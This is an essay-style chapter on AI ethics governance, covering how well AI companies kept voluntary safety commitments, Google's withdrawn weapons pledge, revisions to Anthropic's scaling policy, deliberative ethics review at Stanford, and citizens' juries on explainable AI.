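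Tax evasion in the game was also a simple temptation, since every player knew what honesty required. An oath can remind people of a duty they already recognise, but it can't help them choose which measure of fairness to use in a hiring model. People who draft codes should test several wordings before adopting one, because even specialists are bad at predicting which will work.

### Scoring the 2023 White House promises

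Codes are harder to enforce on companies than on their employees, because few outsiders can discipline a company the way it can discipline its staff. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations.

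In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from the original wording, and gave a company one point for each indicator its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored every company, using material available by the end of 2024. They agreed in about 76 per cent of cases, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

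The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, took the top six places. The companies did much better on some promises than on others.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
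| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Report uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk named in the commitment | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Empower its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Have a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Every company described what its models could do, which it had a commercial reason to do anyway. Protecting models from theft brings in no customers directly. The average score for that commitment was about 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

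The scores could be too low, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies chose to publish. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their promises. A careful company might have good reasons to say little about security, since a detailed account of its defences could help a thief. A score of zero therefore means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence, and the company may have kept the promise in private.

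Other scores are probably too high. The companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because half of them made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 per cent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company did other things that undermined them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse.

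The scores also do not show whether the promises changed anything. The researchers had no scores from before 2023 and no comparison with companies that never signed, whereas the studies of Responsible Care compared members with non-members. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better. If so, high scores are partly the result of companies promising what they were already doing.

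They recommend that future commitments state exactly what would count as keeping them, fit the kind of company that signs, and let the public verify the result. For instance, a company could publish a report six months after signing that says what it has done about each promise. The White House accord of 2026 follows this advice only in part, since none of its four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

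At the Seoul summit of 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would still have scored only 52 per cent.

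These scores measure the quality of the documents, and a company might do more or less than its framework requires. It is too early to score the 2026 accord.

### Google's pledge on weapons

A company can also change a promise it finds inconvenient, as Google did with its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Google made the pledge in response to pressure over Project Maven, its contract for drone work for the US military. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition against the project in April 2018 and dozens resigned the following month. In June, the company published a set of AI principles.

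Google's *AI Principles* included a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue". As Data Center Dynamics quotes it, the section ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted at the time that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had not said how the company would be accountable for keeping to the principles.

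Google's AI principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. It also lacked government certifications for part of the work, so the principles may not have been decisive. Google's decision to let the Maven contract expire is weaker evidence, because Google made it in response to employee protests, a few days before it published the principles.

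On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. According to the Jersey Evening Post (2025), Google promises in the new text to use "appropriate human oversight", due diligence and feedback mechanisms to keep its work in line with aims that include users' goals, social responsibility and "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Senior Google leaders Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change in a blog post, writing that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025) quotes them arguing that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google (2026) later said the revised principles reflected its "latest understanding" of the opportunities and risks.

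The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that vague language had replaced a promise. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out that the change came a few weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

The argument about democracies is a serious reason to work with democratic armed forces, but the 2018 principles already allowed that for purposes such as search and rescue. The argument does not justify dropping every limit on weapons instead of writing a narrower one, such as a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Under the old rule, an outsider who learned of a contract could compare it with the list. Under the new one, Google decides how much human oversight is appropriate, so it could defend almost any contract with a democratic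 government.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's retreat from a promise to pause is harder to judge, because the company explained its reasons more fully and replaced the promise with something else. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. If a model became dangerous enough, for example by being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready.

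The original text of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by PC Gamer, said the policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

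Anthropic (2026) reports that meeting the standard in its own policy led it to build increasingly accurate classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic has an interest in praising its own policy, but outsiders have been able to test these safeguards because the company pays people who find ways around them.

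On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. The new version separates what the company commits to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons remain commitments. Some stricter measures, including security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, are now recommendations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version in force in early December, says that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

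Anthropic's main argument is that a careful developer who holds back alone leaves the lead to careless rivals. It adds that such a developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found its own thresholds hard to apply. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

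Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the old promise was weaker than it looked because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of ability without equivalent ones. The first version allowed this only in an extreme emergency, and the second made the exception much broader. OpenAI added a comparable exception to its own framework in April 2025. Many people still took Anthropic's promise as binding, and the company did not correct them.

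The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some of them now consider safety promises from any AI company worthless. Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They thought that without the promise, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

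Williams and Freund became more positive after reading the new policy more closely. They think it is better to admit that a promise is unrealistic than to keep it on paper and ignore it. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could have triggered very costly measures. In return for dropping the promise, the company agreed to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals with updates on its progress. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets the goals and mostly judges its own performance.

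Anthropic's current policy does promise a delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up AI research. The company will delay if it clearly leads its rivals and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors can make such an argument and it has not yet matched their precautions. In the most likely situation, a close race against at least one careless rival, the policy does not require a delay, though it says the company would "strongly consider" one.

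Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed a model anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that it had put off the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

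Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not treat the delay as a disaster. A coalition of critics organised by the Center for AI Safety had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help to build the next one, but the company's own trial will last only 14 days.

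The delay weakens the argument that a company in a close race cannot risk stopping on its own, at least when the stop lasts only a few weeks. A defender of the February rewrite could reply that a company can risk a delay of six weeks but not a pause of a year. The episode also counts a little against codes. Amodei presented the delay as the company's own initiative, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he argued for legislation to slow the most advanced development. He still considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable. A company can end a voluntary delay whenever it chooses, and outsiders have no published standard for judging in January whether it has done enough.

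### When a revision is learning and when it is erosion

A company that never revised its code would soon be following rules written for obsolete systems. Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them that year, and some of the changes were sensible. For example, it first required a full round of tests after every three months of improvements to a model, then extended the interval to six months because three left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

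A company's reason for changing a rule is the best guide to whether it has learned something. A company is learning if it relaxes a rule because new evidence shows that the danger is smaller than people feared, or that the rule does not reduce it. If it relaxes the rule only because the rule has become harder to keep, it is weakening its promise, even if it is candid about this. Google gave reasons for wanting to do more national security work, but it did not claim to have found that AI weapons were less dangerous than it thought in 2018.

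Anthropic gave reasons of both kinds. It had learned from its difficulty with thresholds how poorly anyone can measure a model's abilities. It also argued that pausing while rivals continued would make the world less safe, which could be true but is very convenient for a company that would rather not pause. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise because of a prediction, although the old footnote would have released it if the prediction came true.

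The timing of a change matters too. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered the threat from sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model. Eight days later the company released the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said that so few employees could carry out such a theft that they hardly affected the risk. That may be correct, but a company that relaxes a standard just before having to meet it has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The change would have been easier to trust if an independent reviewer had agreed with it.

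As companies learn, some of their rules should also become stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports. In July it promised to disclose whenever it removes something from the public version of a report. The same July revision narrowed access to the complete reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

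Outsiders can judge a revision more easily if the new rule is as easy to check as the old one. Anthropic's safety goals have dates, which makes them easier to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met one of them almost three months early. The goal was for its automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and meeting a research goal conflicts less with its business than stopping work on a product would.

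Boddington's warning about small revisions applies here too, but Anthropic keeps the old versions of its policy on its website with the changes marked, so gradual changes are easy to trace. Its board must approve changes, in consultation with the Trust. However, the company can wait until the day a new version takes effect to publish it, so the public may not learn that a promise has been dropped until it no longer applies. A notice period of a month or two would give employees and critics time to object while the old promise was still in force.

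## Reflective ethics: deciding by deliberation

People who revise a code of ethics can't derive the new rule from the old one, and an engineer facing a case nobody foresaw when the code was written can't derive an answer from it. Both have to reason about the matter themselves. In reflective ethics, this reasoning is the main part of ethics. People work out what to do in the case at hand and ask whether the existing rules fit it.

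Reflective ethics requires more than intuition. A manager who feels uneasy about a product has a reason to look closer, but she also has to say what troubles her so that colleagues can test her concern. People still start from the code of ethics and need a good reason to depart from it.

Risk assessment covers only part of an ethical decision. A hospital that wants to monitor its nurses with software can estimate how likely the data are to leak and how much harm a leak would do. But even if nothing ever leaked, the hospital would still have to decide whether to watch its nurses so closely.

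Reflective ethics draws on two older ideas. The first is Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and to act well on it. He observed that young people can become good at geometry but not practically wise, because wisdom takes experience. If he was right, a company can't give its engineers good judgement by handing them a document.

The other idea is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People compare their general principles with their firm judgements about particular cases. Where the two conflict, they adjust whichever they are less sure of, and continue until everything is consistent. An engineer who believes that software should treat all users identically may qualify that principle when she notices that her voice assistant fails people who stammer. In another case she might keep the principle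 and give up a judgement she can't defend. Morton (2021), in *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity*, drew on observations of research ethics committees discussing 17 applications. She argues that the idea helps explain how reviewers decide and lets them examine their own habits.

### Why a list of values leaves developers without an answer

Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, argue that codes of ethics cannot guide software teams, who should instead deliberate during development. Like Mittelstadt and Munn, they complain that the values in codes are too general to settle a particular case.

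They illustrate this with privacy and transparency. A badly designed product may do poorly on both, and its developers can then improve one without harming the other. Eventually, more of one means less of the other. The right trade-off then depends on how people will use the product. Many people would accept location tracking of professional athletes to catch doping, but not of holidaymakers using a navigation app.

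Gogoll and colleagues expect bad habits to follow. Developers may pick whichever value is cheapest to implement or supports what they already wanted to do. They may grow indifferent to a code that could justify almost anything, or consult it only when the product is finished. Many will fall back on gut feeling, which is least reliable in new situations.

The argument is conceptual, and the paper has no data on how often developers behave like this. It applies mainly to codes that list values without giving specific rules. It shows that codes are insufficient rather than useless, and the alternative Gogoll and colleagues propose begins with the values in existing codes.

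They add that companies can't simply hand ethical decisions to specialists. For example, people in Europe can ask Google to remove certain search results about them. In at least some cases, an engineer who flagged a request as a bug effectively made the final decision, without a check by the lawyers. Putting an ethicist on every team would be expensive, and too few ethicists understand software.

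### A procedure for development teams

The procedure, Ethical Deliberation in Agile Processes, is meant for teams that build software in short cycles and revise their plans as they go. It begins after others have made the larger decisions. In the paper's main example, a robot that cares for old people, society decides whether such robots are acceptable, a company decides to build one, and a project team decides what it should be able to do. The developers then choose how to implement each feature. If they notice that someone above them has overlooked a serious issue, they have a duty to raise it.

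The team then works through three steps:

1. **Identify the values at stake.** Developers look at published codes and at the values of their company, their society and themselves. The robot could help people live independently for longer, but it needs a camera, which threatens their privacy.
2. **Examine those values.** Developers ask whether they would want the feature in every similar situation, whether its benefits outweigh its costs, and which attitudes it would encourage or undermine. These tests come from three traditions in moral philosophy. The developers also consider how the answers fit into a way of life that people would want.
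3. **Find a design that works technically.** The robot has to see that someone has fallen, but it could blur the images, avoid recording some scenes altogether, or let only doctors see what it stores.

The tests in the second step can give conflicting results, and the procedure has no formula for combining them. Gogoll and colleagues accept this because they regard deliberation as a skill that people learn by practice. A more serious limit is that developers do not decide whether the product should exist. For example, they could protect a patient's privacy well while building a robot that leaves her with no human company.

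*Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design* (2023) describes a trial in which 12 master's students used the procedure for more than three months while building workplace software. The researchers found that it helped the students reflect on their projects. But they gave the students suitable time and resources, which commercial teams often lack, and more reflection may not lead to better software. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) praises the procedure but objects that it assumes organisations are more capable than they are, since most cannot yet meet even their own main goals.

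Gogoll himself later gave reasons, in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), why deliberation by developers may fall short. He imagines a developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes them. Her managers know who the users are and how such a delay might hurt them. She sees the delay as a technical compromise, so she doesn't mention it. If she did raise it as an ethical problem, colleagues might discount her opinion because ethics is not her job. Training could help her recognise the problem, and a meeting could bring her together with the managers, but neither alone would make them take her seriously. Gogoll concludes that an organisation has to deal with all these obstacles at once.

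### Why companies leave little room for reflection

In *What is AI Ethics?*, Alpsancar (2023) sorts what the AI industry does in the name of ethics into setting rules, following them and checking compliance. She argues that each requires reflection.

Companies and professional bodies write codes, but somebody has to decide who may write them, whom they bind and what their values mean. Alpsancar cites a study of prominent AI codes that found their authors tended to treat the arrival of AI as inevitable and leave experts to steer it. Authors who assume AI is inevitable are unlikely to ask whether a particular system should exist.

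Developers follow a code by trying to build its values into their products. Like Mittelstadt, Alpsancar points out that developers have to interpret each value and justify their interpretation. She recommends treating these interpretations as provisional, because AI systems change in use and people find uses for them that their makers did not foresee.

Boards and auditors check compliance. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, reviews the company's decisions about removing posts. Critics complain that the board draws attention away from how Meta's algorithms select what people see. A board like this can apply a company's rules carefully while nobody asks whether the rules cover the right things.

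Alpsancar thinks companies leave little room for such questions because deliberation takes time and money, and they value speed and profit. She draws on research into ethics staff in Silicon Valley, whom companies hired mainly to avoid bad publicity and tougher regulation. The researchers found a culture in which people believed that the industry's talented staff could solve problems without outside help, every problem had a technical solution, and ethics must not interfere with profits. Ethics staff in such a company can suggest improvements to a product but will struggle to argue for abandoning it. Alpsancar therefore wants clearer regulation and more professional standards, so that reflection doesn't depend on an employer's goodwill.

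Newer evidence partly supports her. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Awareness of ethical problems had grown and work on them had become more routine, but practitioners often still lacked the training and organisational support to do it well. Only two of the studies included a controlled experiment, so the evidence on what the obstacles are is much stronger than the evidence on how to remove them.

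### What deliberation adds to a hard case

The company with the hiring model had to choose between 32 and 40 places for minority applicants, and it could not make that choice by consulting the word "fairness" in its code. People deliberating about the choice might begin by asking why the shortlist had only 200 places. There were 250 qualified applicants, so if the company could identify them, it could interview them all by adding 50 interviews. The two groups' selection rates would still differ, but no qualified applicant would lose a place to another. A manager who only checks whether the shortlist complies with the code has no reason to question the shortlist's length.

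If the company can't afford more interviews, it still has to choose a number. It can then record which one it chose, why, who disagreed and what they said. A later manager or an auditor could examine those reasons, but would learn almost nothing from a ticked box marked "fairness considered".

The record should also state what would lead the company to reconsider its decision. The company might do so after the next 1,000 applications, or sooner if a manual check shows that the model misses qualified people from one group more often than those from other groups. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) make a similar proposal for research on people in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*. They argue that advance approval has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers, and that reviewers should also look back at studies.

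### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University has made written reflection a condition of research funding. American universities have boards that protect people who take part in studies, but under federal rules these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying the research. An AI project that uses no human subjects may therefore get no ethical review. In Stanford's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein says the idea for a new kind of review came from an email in which his colleague Debra Satz pointed out this gap. Research funders leave a similar gap because, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), they mostly ask applicants how their work will benefit society, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm.

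*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the Ethics and Society Review. Researchers applying for grants from a Stanford AI institute submitted a statement on how their project could harm society, groups within it or people elsewhere in the world. For smaller grants, the statement was about a page long. Researchers also had to state a principle for reducing each risk and show how their design applied it. After the institute chose the proposals it wanted to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each one and could approve it, comment or ask for a reply. The institute released the money only when this process was complete.

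One large project aimed to build AI tutors. The panel pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those who were easiest to engage and neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to work with experts on educational equality, to test the system with diverse groups and to design it for use with a teacher in the room.

The panel got less from a project on sensors that detect stress at work, which employers could use to spy on staff. The researchers at first promised only to take privacy seriously. After discussion, they agreed to explain the privacy protections in every paper they published, but an employer who buys such a sensor can ignore those papers.

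| Measure in the first year | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 41 (6 large, 35 small) |
| Proposals the panel sent back for a reply | All 6 large, 10 of the 35 small |
| Small proposals in which the panel raised a new issue | 26 of 35 |
| Surveyed researchers who said the review influenced their design | 58% (67% of those asked for a reply) |
| Interviewed researchers who could name a concrete change | 4 of 16 |
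| Proposals the panel finally supported | All 41 |

One of the four who named a change rewrote the main research question so the project would lead with privacy. Another researcher said the panel's concerns were about data collection, which was already finished.

These results are promising but weak. Researchers on 23 of the 35 small projects answered the survey, and they were judging their own work. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure attitudes beforehand, and a few applicants had chosen the grant because of the review. *Ethics and society review*, the journal version of the study, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for the 58 per cent figure. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37 per cent of those the panel had not asked for a reply would do so only if required.

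By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million of AI research, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024), which awards the grants. Reviewers or applicants had raised bias in 80 per cent of projects and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent. In one project, researchers planned a model to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised while writing their statement that somebody could use it to design poisons. They consulted officials, companies and other scientists, decided that existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the panel, which began developing a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. An applicant who only had to follow the existing guidance could have gone ahead.

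### Why the timing matters

Reviews that come late seem to change much less. At the main AI conferences, reviewers can flag an ethical problem in a finished paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced 446 papers that were flagged at one conference, rejected or withdrawn, and later resubmitted or released elsewhere. The authors changed the relevant methods or procedures in only 76 of them, or 17 per cent. In another 153 they mainly changed the wording, and in the other 217 they changed nothing related to the problem.

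The researchers also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after a rejection. Some flags may have been mistaken, and the study could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Its 17 per cent is not comparable with Stanford's 58 per cent, because Nishi and colleagues compared versions of papers, whereas Stanford asked researchers for their own opinion. But the study fits the reasoning behind Stanford's design that people reconsider more readily before they have collected their data and while someone else still controls the funding.

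An experiment unrelated to AI gives stronger evidence that discussion can change conduct. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 philosophy students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving, and reported the results in 2020. Campus receipts showed that meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent of food purchases in the first group and stayed at 52 per cent in the second. But the first group had read an article against eating meat, so persuasion may have contributed as much to the change as deliberation did.

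### Objections to deliberation

Deliberation is slow. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange with the panel takes one to two weeks, a delay that matters more to a company about to launch a product than to an academic waiting for a grant. Nearly all the researchers Bernstein and colleagues interviewed said they would not have time for a heavier process. The usual solution is to deliberate selectively. Most of the small Stanford proposals needed no reply, and Bernstein and colleagues think a first check by staff could halve the number that academics have to read. A company could likewise apply its rules to routine decisions and deliberate only on those that are new, affect many people or would be hard to undo.

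Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a company has deliberated well. They can test whether it encrypts its data, but a thoughtful memo and a cynical one may look alike. The promises that come out of deliberation are easier to check. One Stanford team working on satellite images promised to test its models around the world, particularly in Africa, and anyone can look for those results. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask researchers for a yearly update, but neither their study nor the 2024 letter reports how many kept their promises. Nishi and colleagues suggest that authors should have to tell the next conference, in confidence, about earlier ethics flags and whether they responded by changing the research or disputing the concern. A company could similarly give its auditor a list of unresolved objections.

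Employees may also reason toward the conclusion their employer wants. Early Stanford applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, until the organisers began requiring a plan to reduce it. Expertise may not protect people from poor reasoning either. Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral puzzles affected their answers, even when asked to reflect carefully.

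Compliance has a similar weakness, since people can also interpret a rule to suit their employer. But a clear rule leaves less room for this than deliberation does, so deliberation needs to include someone who gains nothing from approving the project and has the power to delay it. Stanford's panel could recommend refusing a grant, although the institute kept the final decision. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could similarly require a review before a project can hire new staff.

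Deliberation is weakest when a single mistake would be irreversible. A team can usually correct a bad decision about a shortlist. But if it publishes a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), treating the decision as provisional doesn't help, because others can copy the weights and nobody can recall the copies.

Firm rules are safer than case-by-case deliberation for the gravest harms. The European Union, for example, bans some uses of AI outright and regulates others according to their risk. People still have to deliberate when they write such rules, but they can do so before they face pressure from a launch date or a rival. Under that pressure, a persuasive argument for an exception is more likely to be a rationalisation than a sound reason.

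Someone still has to judge which cases a firm rule covers. A ban on helping to make chemical weapons does not settle whether to build a model that predicts toxicity, since the model could help design weapons but could also help keep dangerous products off the market. A cautious arrangement would let the people deliberating add precautions or extend the ban to a doubtful case, but never grant an exception. Anyone who wanted an exception would have to get the rule changed openly, through a slower process. A ban without exceptions will sometimes stop useful work, as the restrictions after thalidomide did, so there should be few firm rules.

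## Who writes the rules: experts or communities

Academics carry out Stanford's reviews, and Gogoll and colleagues designed their procedure for software developers. Neither process includes the students who will use an AI tutor or the office workers who may have to wear a stress sensor. In community-based ethics, the people a technology affects help work out how its makers and owners should act.

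### Which community, and how much say

The word "community" can mean practitioners, users, or people affected by a system they never chose. For a hiring model, these are the engineers who build it, the recruiters who use it, and the job applicants. A company that talked only to other programmers could truthfully claim to have consulted the community. Recruiters who dislike the model can ask their employer to buy another, but applicants may not even know that a model rejected them, so they have the most to gain from being heard and are the hardest to reach.

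A company that only consults people can ignore their views. They have a say in the decision only if their votes count towards it or the company needs their consent. Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to the police, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 whose members included police officials and AI researchers. Greene, Hoffmann and Stark note in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019) that, according to the company's chief executive, the board could not veto its plans. In 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board opposed a trial of drones armed with Tasers, but after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

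### Four combinations

Who works on AI ethics is a separate question from whether they write general rules or judge particular cases. Experts do both, and so do communities. Critics of AI codes often merge the two questions when they contrast the rules that experts write with the reflection that communities could offer.

| | General rules | Reflection on cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts** | Principles for Accountable Algorithms | Axon's AI ethics board |
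| **Communities** | Te Hiku Media's licence for Māori language data | Citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry |

The Principles for Accountable Algorithms came from a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany. They name five values, including accuracy and auditability, and give developers steps to take and questions to answer about each.

A code can be vague whether experts or communities write it. A community that writes "fairness" into its code still has to choose between 32 and 40 places for minority applicants. A panel of experts can also think hard about a case without hearing from anyone the case affects.

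### The case for experts

Experts know things that take other people years to learn. For example, a panel of job applicants might be satisfied once a company removed names from their applications, but an engineer would know that the model could still give people lower scores because of their school or neighbourhood.

Experts are also quicker, which matters when a company has just found a dangerous flaw in its model and can't wait long for an answer. The organisers of the British citizens' juries sifted 451 applications, interviewed the people they shortlisted and needed five days of each juror's time to answer one question.

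Some of the relevant information is secret for good reason. If a company told a public meeting how people get round its safeguards against biological weapons, it would help others do the same.

These are reasons to give experts certain tasks, but not the whole decision. An engineer can measure how often a diagnostic system makes mistakes, but that doesn't settle how many extra mistakes a hospital should accept in return for decisions that doctors can explain. Boddington adds in *The ethical challenges of artificial intelligence* that AI experts need partners with other perspectives and interests to detect the wider effects of their work.

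### How ethics became a matter for experts

Greene and colleagues examined seven prominent statements on ethical AI issued between December 2015 and May 2018. The statements came from groups including OpenAI, human rights organisations, and the Partnership on AI, an alliance founded by large technology companies. The researchers used frame analysis, which examines what a text presents as the problem, whom it presents as able to solve it, and what it leaves out. One researcher labelled passages by theme, and the other two reviewed the themes and looked for exceptions.

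Greene and colleagues found that the statements described AI as a concern for all humanity but left judgment to a small group, mostly technical experts, followed by lawyers. The Partnership on AI had separate plans for engaging "experts" and "other stakeholders", who ranged from individual users to large corporations. Greene and colleagues summarized the distinction as "Experts make AI happen, Other Stakeholders have AI happen to them." Wide consultation made the statements look legitimate without committing anyone to act on the views collected.

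The statements also focused on better design. None called for the same scrutiny of business decisions or offered not building a system as a real alternative. The Toronto Declaration came closest, suggesting that companies "consider" not deploying a system if the risk to people's rights was too high.

After researchers found that face recognition worked badly on black people, Microsoft promoted its efforts to improve accuracy across skin tones. The technologist and organiser Nabil Hassein asked who would benefit from a system that reliably identified black people. An engineer can treat the uneven error rate as a fault and fix it, but people whom the police already watch closely may not want the system deployed at all. A panel made up only of engineers might never raise that possibility.

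The study covers only seven texts, and the researchers had no access to the discussions in which the organisations chose their members. It also counts human rights lawyers and criminologists as experts, along with engineers. That definition is so broad that almost any organised group would qualify, including many that speak for the people affected.

In Davey's article, Boddington calls for a mix of thinking styles, personalities and political backgrounds, because the technology industry and universities are fairly homogeneous. She also credits citizen groups with improving medicine by watching it closely. In the late 1980s, for example, American AIDS activists learned enough about drug trials to argue with the scientists who ran them, and helped persuade regulators to widen access to experimental drugs.

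Davey supports the call for diversity with research by Lu Hong and Scott Page, but overstates it by describing it as evidence that a diverse group will probably solve a problem better than a uniform group with higher IQs. Hong and Page's 2004 result came from a mathematical model and computer simulations, not from tests on people. The simulated problem-solvers also all used the same standard for a good solution, while people arguing about ethics often don't. A better reason to include outsiders is that they notice harms that insiders overlook.

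### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a group of ordinary people who hear evidence on a policy question for several days, discuss it and reach a conclusion. In February 2019 a social enterprise ran two in England, in Manchester and Coventry, with 18 jurors each. They considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

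The organisers chose jurors to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and comfort with automated decisions. Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses. Some expert witnesses argued for a position and others gave a neutral account. Three independent people checked the materials for bias. The jurors then voted in secret on which of three systems an organisation should use in each of four settings. The table combines the votes of both juries.

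| Setting | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

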